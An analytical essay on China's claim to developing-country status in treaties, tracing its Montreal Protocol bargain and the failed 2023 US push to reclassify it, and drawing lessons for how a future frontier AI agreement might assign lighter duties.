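# China's developing-country status and its obligations under a frontier AI agreement

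## What developing-country status is and why it matters for AI duties

Developing-country status in an international agreement gives a state lighter duties than the other parties, more time to meet them, or help in meeting them. Negotiators wrote such terms for states that had little money and few specialists, and that had usually done little to cause the problem being addressed. China holds the status in the ozone, climate and trade regimes, and its officials still routinely call it a developing country. In People's Daily's *China will continue to strengthen cooperation with World Bank* (2026), a finance ministry official described China as the world's largest developing country.

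China also has the world's second-largest economy and, after the United States, the strongest developers of advanced AI. If governments ever agree binding rules for AI, China may claim terms that earlier negotiators designed for states that lag far behind. *China Is Not a Developing Country*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Beijing already uses the label to collect treaty benefits meant for poor nations. Chinese state media reply that a country with a large economy is not necessarily rich. *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026), a Global Times editorial carried by People's Daily, points to China's output per head and the gap between city and countryside, and warns against loading the country with obligations beyond its stage of development.

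The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about which facts should count, and no general rule of international law settles that question.

### What a treaty can vary

Differentiation means giving parties to the same agreement different obligations or benefits. The duties themselves can differ, as when some states must cut a pollutant while others need only slow its growth. Deadlines can differ too, usually through a grace period, which is a fixed delay before an obligation binds. Some parties may report in less detail or less often, and some may pay for compliance while others receive the money. The World Trade Organization (WTO) calls differentiation special and differential treatment. China Daily lists its parts as less market opening, longer transition periods, more freedom in choosing policy instruments, and technical assistance.

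These devices differ in how generous they are. A grace period runs out, and afterwards every state has the same duties. A softer duty lasts until the parties rewrite it or move the state out of the category. Lighter reporting may be the largest concession where states distrust each other, even though it looks like the smallest, because the other states then know less about whether anyone is complying.

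The usual justification for giving developing countries lighter duties is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to act. Most poor countries owe less on both grounds, because a country with little industry has polluted little and can afford little. For China, the two grounds may imply different duties on AI, because its companies contribute a great deal to frontier development while its average income is middling.

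### Three ways to decide who counts

Treaty-makers have used a numerical test, a fixed list and self-declaration.

An agreement can use a numerical test, a fixed list or self-declaration to decide which states qualify for developing-country treatment. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, gives developing countries an easier schedule if their consumption of those chemicals per person stays under a ceiling. The 1992 UN climate convention lists developed countries in its annexes, and China is not among them. At the WTO, states declare their own category, but other members can challenge a state's decision to use the provisions for developing countries.

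Other regimes rely on socio-economic criteria a little less consistently than The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics* suggests when it treats self-declaration as an exception. The climate annexes were not based on an income formula, and the ozone treaty's ceiling applies only to states that already count as developing, a term the treaty does not define.

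The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich economies, keeps the list of countries for which cheap finance from donors counts as official aid. Its donor members remove a country, if they all agree, after three straight years above the World Bank's high-income line. The OECD's *Draft Vision and Update on Discussions on Country eligibility and ODA graduation* (2026) credits this rule with being simple and predictable, but also records the complaint that income per head misses fragility, exposure to climate shocks and access to other finance. It warns that a broader index could take years to build and would still need a cut-off.

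Income per person can also change because statisticians revise their estimates. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan rose an income group in July 2026 largely because its statisticians revised their estimate of the economy's size up by nearly 10%. Togo rose mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%. If a treaty had tied duties directly to income per person, both countries' obligations would have changed even though people there lived much as before.

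A list or a self-declaration avoids such accidents, but neither ends a state's developing-country status automatically. Somebody has to propose the change, and the state concerned has a strong incentive to refuse.

### One country, several statuses

No definition spans these regimes, so China's category changes from one body to the next.

| Body or treaty | How a country gets its category | China's category |
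|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Developing country with low use per person of the controlled chemicals | Developing |
| 1992 climate convention | Annexes name the developed countries | Outside those annexes |
| WTO | Self-declaration | Developing, but seeks no new special treatment |
| OECD aid list | Income below the World Bank's line, with removal by consensus | Recipient (2024–2025 list) |
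| World Bank income groups | Income per person | Upper-middle income |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | The IMF's own grouping | Emerging and developing economy |

The World Bank and IMF labels come from Defense.info's *China's Developing Country Status*, and the aid listing comes from the University of Messina's *Countries by group according to OECD DAC List of ODA Recipients* (2024). The WTO entry reflects a Chinese announcement of September 2025, which Moritsugu and Keaten (2025) reported in *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs*. Their headline overstates the change, since China gave up future benefits but kept the status.

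A contributor to China Diplomacy (2025), a Chinese foreign-policy site, defended the developing-country label on political grounds, because developing countries share demands and China wants to press them jointly. The contributor granted that a group of more than 100 countries has limited analytical value, and that China resembles a developed country far more than it resembles Somalia. In Marketplace's *China, the world's second largest economy, considers itself "developing." Why?* (2026), Yeling Tan, a professor of public policy at Oxford, traced China's attachment to the label to 1974, when Mao Zedong spoke of a first, a second and a third world. China has aligned itself with the poorer countries ever since.

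### China's income and the World Bank's line

The most common figure in this argument is gross national income per person, which is everything a country's residents earn, at home and abroad, divided by the population. The World Bank sorts countries by it every July. In July 2026, China was at $14,230 and the high-income threshold was $14,375, according to an Our World in Data text that HumanProgress reposted. The gap was $145, or about 1%, down from $275 a year earlier, when China was at $13,660 and the threshold was $13,935, according to The Daily Star's *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years*. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Challenge China's Status as a Developing Country* puts China's income per person in 1990 at $330.

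In *High-income status seen around corner* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026), Sun Xuegong, an economist at a Chinese state research academy, said China would probably cross the high-income threshold within one or two years. This is not certain, because the threshold rises with inflation in the big economies and Chinese income has to grow faster than it does. If both grew over the next year at the same pace as the last, Chinese income would end up about five dollars below the threshold. Exchange rates could also affect whether China crosses. China Daily, using official Chinese data and current exchange rates, put 2025 income at about $14,503, which would have been above the threshold, but the World Bank smooths exchange rates over three years.

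Crossing the high-income line would not by itself change China's status under any of the treaties in the table. The ozone, climate and trade regimes don't use the line to decide which countries are developing, and it doesn't determine who may borrow from the World Bank. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains that the thresholds began in the late 1980s as an offshoot of lending policy, that the Bank now uses a separate classification for its loans, and that the income groups serve mainly for statistics. The World Bank itself says more loosely that the groups "inform" which countries get cheap loans and aid, which does not mean that they decide it. The Global Times has an interest in playing down the threshold, but its editorial cites real precedents. Chile, Uruguay, Panama and Costa Rica have all crossed it in recent years, and the editorial says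 most of the world still regards them as developing or emerging economies.

The aid list is the exception, but it changes slowly. The OECD reviews it every three years, with one review due in the second half of 2026. If China crossed the high-income threshold in July 2027 and stayed above it, the OECD could first remove it from the list in the 2029 review under the present rule.

A country can also stop receiving benefits while keeping the developing-country label. Under the World Bank's *China Country Partnership Framework (CPF) FY26-31*, the Bank will lend China no more than $2 billion over the period and expects China to stop borrowing by the end of it. China and the Bank agreed to this while China was still a middle-income country. Any new agreement therefore raises two separate questions, what to call China and what benefits it should get, and governments have sometimes found the second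 easier to settle.

### What an AI agreement could require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them with very large amounts of computing power, or compute, mainly from specialised chips. A treaty would need a compute or capability threshold to define which models it covers, and a way to revise that threshold as models improve.

Frontier AI obligations are the duties that would fall on states hosting this kind of development. There are four main kinds:

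- Reporting: telling other governments or an international body about large training runs and serious incidents.
- Testing: checking a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before its release.
- Inspection: letting outsiders confirm that the reports are true and that the tests took place. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could check constraints on frontier development.
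- Limits: a ceiling on training, or a pause. OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development when needed, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

As of early December 2026, no binding global agreement imposes any of these. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, found that many initiatives rested on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The statements of 2026 are more specific but still not binding. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an institution that could set standards and enable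 verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Britain, France and Japan then joined six other governments and nine companies in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. That declaration, which neither the United States nor China signed, covers evaluation, disclosure, incident reporting and the means to shut a model down.

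China has taken part in some international AI efforts. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, a Chinese vice minister signed the general declaration on the first day, but China did not sign the next day's agreement on testing, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the treaty creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), so the treaty is hardly global.

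The two leading powers, the United States and China, have less in writing between them. Presidents Trump and Xi finished their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), though their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described that channel as a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reported that talks were only beginning and that the agenda included assessing models before deployment.

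Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Declaration includes a developing-country category. The appeal calls for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, without tying that assistance to developing-country status. The Paris Declaration assigns responsibility to all actors "based on their role in this ecosystem", which differentiates them by what they do rather than by how rich their country is.

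A later, binding text might well include the developing-country category, and its effect would fall mainly on China. Most developing countries host no frontier development. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, for example, but a clause excusing it from reporting training runs would have no effect because it has none to report. The same clause would exempt China, or delay its duties, and China is one of the two countries that matter most to the agreement. Whether China qualified would depend on the rule for assigning status. Under self-declaration, it could claim the lighter terms whenever it liked. Under an income test set at the World Bank's line, it would qualify today but might stop qualifying in 2027 because of a movement in the exchange rate. Under a test of total compute, it would probably not qualify.

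## How China won its terms in the Montreal Protocol

China stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, demanded money, and joined in 1991, after the members had agreed to provide it. Calling itself a developing country had not been enough to get China the terms it wanted.

The treaty controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It first covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and three halons, used to put out fires.

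### Article 5 and the 0.3 kg test

The original wording of Article 5(1) is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printing of the treaty. A party could delay the controls by ten years if it was a developing country and its yearly consumption of the listed chemicals was below 0.3 kg per person. It had to meet the 0.3 kg test on the day the treaty began to bind it, or at some later time within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, so the test closed on 1 January 1999. Negotiators later wrote that date into the article itself, in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990). (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, which hosts the treaty's secretariat.)

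Developed countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, cut it by a fifth from July 1993 and halve it from July 1998. An Article 5 party, meaning a state that passed the test, could take each step ten years later, but had to keep its consumption under 0.3 kg per person while it waited. It then had to measure its cuts from its average consumption in 1995–97, or from 0.3 kg per person if that was lower. For most poor countries the average was lower, so they had a reason to let consumption rise until 1997.

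"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. The unit is the ODP (ozone-depleting potential) tonne, so ten tonnes of a chemical with a potential of 0.1 count as one.

The parties decided at their first meeting which states counted as developing. UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) counted 79 developing countries among 123 parties. Only 39 had sent in figures that put them under the threshold. The other 40 had sent incomplete data or none, and the secretariat gave them the status provisionally.

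### What 0.3 kg per person allowed China

*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that a spokesman for China's environment agency put the country's population at 1.1 billion shortly before China joined. At 0.3 kg per person, that comes to 330,000 tonnes a year. The table compares this with what China and the United States consumed. The 1990 figure comes from IndexMundi's *Consumption of all Ozone-Depleting Substances in ODP metric tons*, a repost of United Nations data, and the others come from the treaty secretariat's tables in UNEP (2000).

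| Measure | ODP tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| China's ceiling (1.1 billion people × 0.3 kg) | 330,000 |
| China, 1990, all ozone-depleting chemicals | 59,674 |
| China, 1995–97 average, CFCs and halons | 92,005 |
| United States, 1986, CFCs and halons | 363,767 |

So China could have consumed about nine-tenths as much in total as the United States did in 1986 and still qualified for the easier schedule. The United States had some 240 million people that year and used about 1.5 kg per person. China's actual consumption in 1990 was about 0.05 kg per person, so it could have grown more than fivefold within the limit. The 1990 figure is slightly too high, because it includes chemicals the test did not count.

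The ceiling also rose with the population. By 1998 China had 1.26 billion people and a ceiling of about 377,000 tonnes, more than the US total for 1986. Zhao and Ortolano noted in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that China had by then become the world's largest consumer and producer of these chemicals, with 30% of world consumption in 1997. This was partly because the rich countries had stopped using them. China's consumption per person was still only roughly a fifth of the threshold.

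Small, richer countries could fail the same test. The first list of contributors to the treaty's fund, in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), classified Bahrain, Malta, Panama, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as developing countries outside Article 5. Malta, with fewer than 400,000 people, owed $6,276 a year. At the same meeting, a delegate from another developing country complained that its consumption per person left it stranded between the two sets of rules.

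I would expect any per-person test to do this to China, whatever the treaty counts, and compute would be no exception.

Article 5 did not limit a country's total consumption or test its income. Those omissions mattered later, when the United States sought to reclassify China and when the 2016 Kigali Amendment gave China a later schedule for another family of chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons.

### Why China stayed out in 1987

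Chinese ministries disagreed about whether to join the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano reconstructed the debate from interviews with officials, conducted mostly in 1997. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals, and it feared slower growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that imported substitutes would close CFC plants, most of which were new. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted to join because it expected to lose export markets otherwise.

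In 1987 China's cabinet, the State Council, asked the environment agency to coordinate a study of costs and benefits. After the study, the ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. The 1987 text only committed its parties to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, and it did not create a fund or specify any amounts.

The substitutes were expensive. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* lists CFC-11, a common refrigerant, at $0.50 a pound in 1987, compared with a projected $3 for a replacement refrigerant in 1994. New equipment would add to the cost.

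### What each side could threaten

China's leverage was its future CFC consumption. Pfluger counted twelve CFC factories in China by 1989, when hundreds of millions of households there had no refrigerator. Talbot cited a projection that world CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined and made full use of the ten-year delay. Pfluger describes the projected increase as a doubling of the 1986 level.

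The 0.3 kg cap would not have allowed quite that much. At their 1998 populations, the four countries could together have consumed about 783,000 ODP tonnes. The developed countries in the secretariat's tables consumed about 1,088,000 in 1986, and the 1987 treaty required them to halve their CFC consumption. Even if they had also halved their halon consumption, the two groups' combined total could still have been about a fifth above that 1986 figure. The projection looks too high, but the worry behind it was sound, because the four countries could have cancelled the entire cut while obeying the rules, and outside the treaty they would have had no cap.

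The parties to the protocol used trade as leverage. Under Article 4 of the 1987 text, they had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-parties too, although a party could opt out by objecting to the list. For goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, they promised only to study whether a ban was feasible. Zhao and Ortolano overstate the text when they describe Article 4 as prohibiting all three kinds of trade, but the Chinese ministries had good reason to worry about refrigerator exports.

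China also depended on imports, which met 40% of its CFC consumption in 1991. The original treaty barred Article 5 parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, starting in 1993. It only discouraged developed countries from doing so, by counting such exports as their own consumption. The 1990 amendment extended the ban to every party. If China had stayed out, it would have lost most of its legal foreign supply just as domestic demand was rising.

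### The bargain of 1989–1991

In March 1989 Britain hosted a conference in London on saving the ozone layer. According to Pfluger, China's environment commissioner proposed there that industrialised countries pay for a global fund in full and supply substitutes for free. Chinese delegates brought a proposal for an international fund to the first meeting of the treaty's parties, in Helsinki, the same year.

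China and India argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of the CFCs. China and India also argued that poor countries had to deal with poverty and disease first. India pressed harder than China on technology because it feared depending on chemicals that only foreign companies could make.

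The parties met again in London from 27 to 29 June 1990, with China and India attending as non-parties. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told them that two of the countries that had not joined had over a third of the world's population, and that the treaty could not be meaningful without incentives for such countries. Donors tied part of their funding to more countries joining. According to the meeting report, the fund would have $160 million for 1991–93 and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries became parties. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

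The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties. Incremental costs are the extra costs of complying, such as converting a factory, retiring equipment early, paying royalties or retraining staff. Developed countries would pay according to the United Nations scale of assessments, with no country paying more than 25%. The US share came to $13.3 million a year.

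Developing countries gained power over the treaty as well as money:

- Seven of the fourteen seats on the Fund's executive committee went to Article 5 parties. If consensus failed, a decision needed a majority of each group.
- The same double majority replaced an older rule for tightening the controls, under which the states voting in favour had to represent half of the parties' total consumption.
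- An Article 5 party could give notice that it was unable to comply because the money or technology had not arrived. Nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties had met and considered the matter.

That last provision made China's duties partly conditional on the donors' performance, which a simple grace period does not do.

In return, the controls became much stricter. The 1987 treaty had required developed countries only to halve their CFC consumption and freeze their halon consumption. The parties now agreed to end both by 2000, apart from some essential uses of halons. With the ten-year delay, Article 5 parties had until 2010.

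At the close of the meeting the Indian delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. The Chinese delegate said he would recommend ratification. China ratified in June 1991, with the approval of its legislature. (Pfluger dates this to June 1990, apparently taking the delegate's promise for the act itself.)

The donors tried to stop the deal from becoming a model. One major contributor, which the report does not name, said nobody should view the programme as a precedent for other negotiations. The amendment provides that the Fund is "without prejudice" to future arrangements on other environmental issues.

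### What the Fund paid for

To draw on the Fund, China had to write a national plan, set up an office to run it and report its data every year. The State Council approved the plan in January 1993, and the Fund's executive committee approved it two months later. By then most of the first budget period had passed. That budget was no more than $240 million for all developing countries, so China's share was probably modest, and it received most of its money later.

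At first China applied to the Fund for money project by project. From 1995 the Fund offered a sector approach, which paid a government each year for a whole industry if it met that year's reduction target. China adopted this approach for halons in 1998 and then began extending it to CFC production, car air-conditioning, solvents, tobacco and foams. Pfluger concludes that the Fund covered most of the cost of switching to substitutes.

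Chinese officials doubted the money would last. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short for eligible projects, and some experts believed donors had slowed their payments once developing countries joined. China offered to take its own money later so that others could be paid. In 1996 it said it would meet its obligations provided that it received enough funds and technology.

### What China phased out

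| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Consumption of all ozone-depleting chemicals reached 113,708 ODP tonnes, 91% above 1990 |
| 1996 | Production was 94% and consumption 65% above the targets in China's own plan |
| 1998 | Halon consumption was 22,207 ODP tonnes, 35% below the 1995–97 average; CFC consumption was 55,414, down 4% |
| 1999 | China met the freeze on CFCs on time and the freeze on halons, due in 2002, early |
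| 2004 | Consumption of all ozone-depleting chemicals was 35,486 ODP tonnes, 41% below 1990 |
| July 2007 | China announced an end to making and importing CFCs, two and a half years early |

The 2007 date comes from Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. The separate CFC and halon figures are a better guide to how the bargain worked than the yearly totals for all chemicals, which vary widely. More than half of the 1998 total of 166,991 tonnes, for example, was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and raw material for CFCs that was not part of the 0.3 kg test.

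The 1996 targets were voluntary, so missing them did not breach the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano blame weak administration for the missed targets. The environment agency had little experience of running projects and had left out the local bureaus that normally enforced its rules. More than 1,000 small foam makers got no money, and many had never heard of the Fund or of the need to cut CFCs. The industrial ministries that collected the data also had a reason to overstate consumption, because a higher figure could bring in more aid. From 1997 the agency had local bureaus inspect factories and report their own figures, which it could check against the ministries' figures.

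China's share of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals grew because it was allowed to phase them out later than developed countries. Its share was 48% in 2013, according to Knoema's *Consumption of ozone depleting substances*, although its consumption had fallen to 15,691 ODP tonnes, about a quarter of the 1990 level.

### Did the terms reward holding out?

China's ministries withheld their signature until they got aid. Chinese consumption kept rising in the meantime. UNEP's 1993 report put the increase at 99% by 1991, apparently measured from 1986. The Fund then helped pay to replace an industry that China had only recently built. Demand for refrigerators explains those factories better than any plan to be paid for closing them, but another government could still conclude that a large country benefits from building up an industry before it signs an agreement to restrict it.

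DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, saw a further danger that large developing countries might take the benefits and then refuse to give up the chemicals when their grace period ended. She thought this risk followed directly from the inducements the treaty offered them to join, though she acknowledged that there may have been no reasonable alternative. China, however, announced the end of its CFC production ahead of the deadline, but scientists later detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11.

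The argument for paying is that it cost little compared with the damage it could prevent. The donors together initially pledged $53.3 million a year, while China's consumption alone could have grown to near the US level of 1986. Mexico, Egypt, Ghana and others had joined before the Fund existed and qualified for it on the same terms as China, so the money did not go only to countries that had refused to sign.

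It is harder to establish whether China would have joined without the Fund. Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the dominant incentive, ahead of China's wish to look like a responsible power. However, many of their informants worked for the environment agency, which had gained staff, foreign travel and authority over other ministries through the Fund, so they had reason to rate it highly. The timing still supports Zhao and Ortolano's view, because China set aid as its condition for joining and ratified within a year of getting it.

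Offers of aid did not always persuade China to accept new controls. In 1992 the parties added methyl bromide, a pesticide, to the treaty. More than a decade after joining the treaty, China had still not ratified that amendment, even though this made it ineligible for further aid related to the chemical. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly feared for their crops, and the environment agency could not overrule them.

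Trade pressure probably mattered too, since the Ministry of Light Industry had wanted to join for the sake of exports before anyone offered money. India was less enthusiastic about the treaty than China but ratified it anyway to get the aid and avoid the trade restrictions. Pfluger concludes from the two cases that payments worked because they were backed by the threat of sanctions, and that agreements without a workable balance of the two will probably not have the same success.

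## The attempt to remove China from the ozone treaty's developing-country list

In September 2022, thirty-one years after China joined the Montreal Protocol, the US Senate told the US government to ask for China to be removed from the treaty's list of developing countries. No party had tried to change another party's classification before. The attempt stalled in a dispute over a meeting's agenda.

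The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. It requires most developed countries to cut HFCs by 40% by 2024 and 85% by 2036. China only had to freeze its consumption in 2024 and has until 2045 to cut it by 80%.

### The Senate's condition

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds it needed. Just before, it had voted 96–0 to add language to the resolution from two Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah and Dan Sullivan of Alaska. The final resolution declares that China "is not a developing country" and that the United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies should not treat it as one (Congressional Record, 2022). It also sets the condition that the secretary of state propose removing China from Decision I/12E, the parties'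 1989 list of developing countries, before their 35th meeting in 2023.

The condition required the US government to send a proposal, but American membership did not depend on whether it was accepted. Lee and Sullivan both later voted against ratification. Tom Carper, a Democrat who had championed the Kigali Amendment, devoted three sentences to their condition in his speech afterwards and was unsure whether Sullivan was a sponsor. The 96–0 vote shows that hardly anyone in Washington would defend China's status, but senators gave up nothing by voting for the condition.

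The Senate also had little to bargain with. Capito (2022), in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, pointed out that Congress had already passed a law in 2020 requiring an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036. American companies therefore faced the stricter schedule whether or not the Senate ratified the amendment.

How much China gains from its later deadline is disputed. A State Department official told senators in April 2022 that the status gave China no real competitive advantage, because HFCs would soon be obsolete. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group that opposed ratification, argued in *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024) that Chinese industry could go on using cheap HFCs long after American industry had to stop. The Institute also replied to the official that China would not defend the status so stubbornly if it were worthless. That reply is fair about the status in general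 but weaker about HFCs, since China may have been protecting its position in the climate treaties, where much more is at stake.

### Why European governments did not co-sponsor

In the summer of 2023, American officials showed the European Union a draft and looked for co-sponsors. Emails between EU governments, archived as *Montreal Protocol* (2023), record their reactions to it.

Sweden understood the draft to mean that China would take on all the duties of a developed country on 1 January 2025, with no transition. That would have required China to move from a freeze on HFCs to a 40% cut, and from a 67.5% cut in HCFCs, the older refrigerants that HFCs replaced, to a complete phase-out. Finland was not sure that the United States wanted this, and asked whether the aim was only to stop China from drawing on the Multilateral Fund.

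| Government | Response to the American draft | What it preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Ready to co-sponsor | Start with China, then look at similar countries |
| Poland | Welcomed it | Include more countries, but end only their HFC funding and keep their deadlines |
| Sweden | Would not co-sponsor | Encourage China to contribute more money |
| Finland | Would not co-sponsor | Review the criteria for everyone |
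| France | Would not co-sponsor at that stage | Explore an informal agreement that China would not ask for money |
| Germany | No active support; abstain if possible | Seek a consensual solution and limit funding informally |

All six governments were open to China taking less of the Fund's money, but most held back because they needed China's cooperation. Finland noted that China had recently changed its laws, penalties and monitoring after the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, and feared that a quarrel over status would put those changes at risk. Germany made a similar argument, pointing out that China produced and consumed far more of the controlled substances than any other country. China's size was also the main reason for reclassifying it.

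### The agenda dispute in Nairobi

The parties met in Nairobi on 23 October 2023. *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023), by the observer group SilverLining, reports that adopting the agenda, which usually takes a few minutes, took about two hours. China asked the meeting to delete the item the United States had proposed. The United States answered that the rules let any party propose an item before the agenda goes out, and that it had met the deadline. China accepted the United States' right to propose the item, but said that China had an equal right to oppose it.

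According to the *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks, Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that only the state concerned could ask for reclassification, and that the proposal violated China's sovereign rights. The Gambia called the proposal "trivial politicking". Cuba and Venezuela warned about the precedent, Kuwait wanted wider indicators than economic growth, and Bahrain said that past decisions were based on countries' consumption of the chemicals.

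Australia and Canada defended the item only on procedural grounds. Japan came closest to addressing the substance, saying that the treaty's financial arrangements should reflect changes in countries' economic standing. The EU is not listed among the three countries that spoke for the item, and none of the three said outright that China should lose its status.

The Dutch co-chair then proposed adopting the agenda with the item in square brackets and a footnote calling its inclusion "a pending issue", and everyone agreed. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) records no further plenary discussion of the item. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023), most participants believed that "we will not discuss it for a long time".

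Later that week the same governments gave the Multilateral Fund $965 million for 2024–26, the largest budget in its history. The Competitive Enterprise Institute put the expected American share at about 20%.

### What happened afterwards

Senator John Barrasso's bill S. 1035, the Ending China's Unfair Advantage Act of 2023, would have withheld American money from the Multilateral Fund and the UN climate convention until China lost its developing-country status, but it did not become law. A milder 2023 bill, S. 308, would have directed the State Department to seek China's reclassification in every treaty. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says Congress put similar provisions into the defence act that President Biden signed in December 2023.

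Unlike the donors of 1990, the United States offered China nothing in 2023 and threatened nothing if it refused. Barrasso's bill would have added the threat of a cut in the Fund. But a cut would have hurt every developing country that draws on the Fund, not just China, and those countries would probably have blamed Washington.

The item does not appear to have returned to the agenda. When the parties met in Bangkok in October 2024, they put off a decision on whether Palestine should count as an Article 5 party and added requests from Egypt and Switzerland to the agenda. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024) mentions no dispute over China's status in its account of how the parties adopted the agenda. At the end of the week, they endorsed China as one of the seven Article 5 members of the Fund's executive committee for 2025. The classification case in Sollberger,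 Chasek and Gutiérrez's preview of the November 2025 meeting is again Palestine's.

The United States continued to press China in Bangkok, this time over emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The treaty's scientific panel reported that 75–89% of global HFC-23 emissions were missing from countries' reports, and it attributed about 20–50% of the missing emissions to China. The United States and Canada proposed a decision that singled out emissions from eastern China. China objected that the draft "framed a global issue as the problem of one party", and the final text only invites or encourages parties to investigate, without naming any.

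### Whether other states can take the status away

The other parties probably had the legal power to remove China. Its place on the list rests on a decision of the parties, which they can amend at a meeting, so the change would not have needed China's ratification. The parties had put China on the list in 1989, two years before it joined the treaty. German officials thought a vote was possible in principle.

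Both sides relied on Decision IV/7 of 1992, in which the parties noted a recommendation to adopt no general criteria and to consider individually "applications by Parties for classification as developing countries". China concluded that only the state concerned could apply, while the United States concluded that the parties should judge each case on its merits. One delegate in Nairobi observed that the decision covers how a country gains the status but has no procedure for removing it. This reading fits the words best, and if it is right, the decision neither authorises nor forbids removal.

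The parties' practice mattered more than the legal position, because they had always decided such questions by consensus, which let China block its own removal. A vote would also have been hard to win, since developing countries are a large majority of the treaty's 198 parties and one delegate warned that many of them could be removed next.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. If it puts China in a developing-country category and leaves later changes to the parties, China will probably stay there as long as it likes. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to specify in the original text when the lighter duties end, for example on a fixed date or when a country passes a compute threshold. No government would then have to propose removing China from the category.

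The appeal to sovereignty is a stronger argument for keeping China's deadlines than for keeping its funding. China accepted a particular timetable when it accepted the Kigali Amendment, and a stricter one imposed by other states would change the duties it had agreed to. It is harder to see why sovereignty would entitle a country to other governments' money. Poland's suggestion to stop the funding but keep the deadlines avoids most of the objection. Finland made a similar suggestion, to classify China as a developed country but keep it on the developing-country timetable.

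### Economic weight against the treaty's own test

The United States argued that China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled substances, and that it had leading companies in the industries that use them. According to UNEP, China replied that the classification reflected historical responsibility, that developing countries' emissions had been far smaller in total and per person, and that a few economic indicators could not decide a country's status.

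China's historical argument is strong for CFCs, but for HFCs it gets weaker every year that China remains the largest producer.

None of the facts the United States cited concerned Article 5's limit on consumption per person. Sweden said it could not see the technical grounds for removing China, because China met the consumption test and still qualified for development aid. France added that China's income per person was $12,850, below the high-income threshold of $13,845.

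The treaty does not say that a country must be eligible for aid to keep Article 5 status. Finland's legal experts thought this was required, so China might lose the status automatically once it left the aid list. Germany pointed out that Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had all left the aid list and kept their status.

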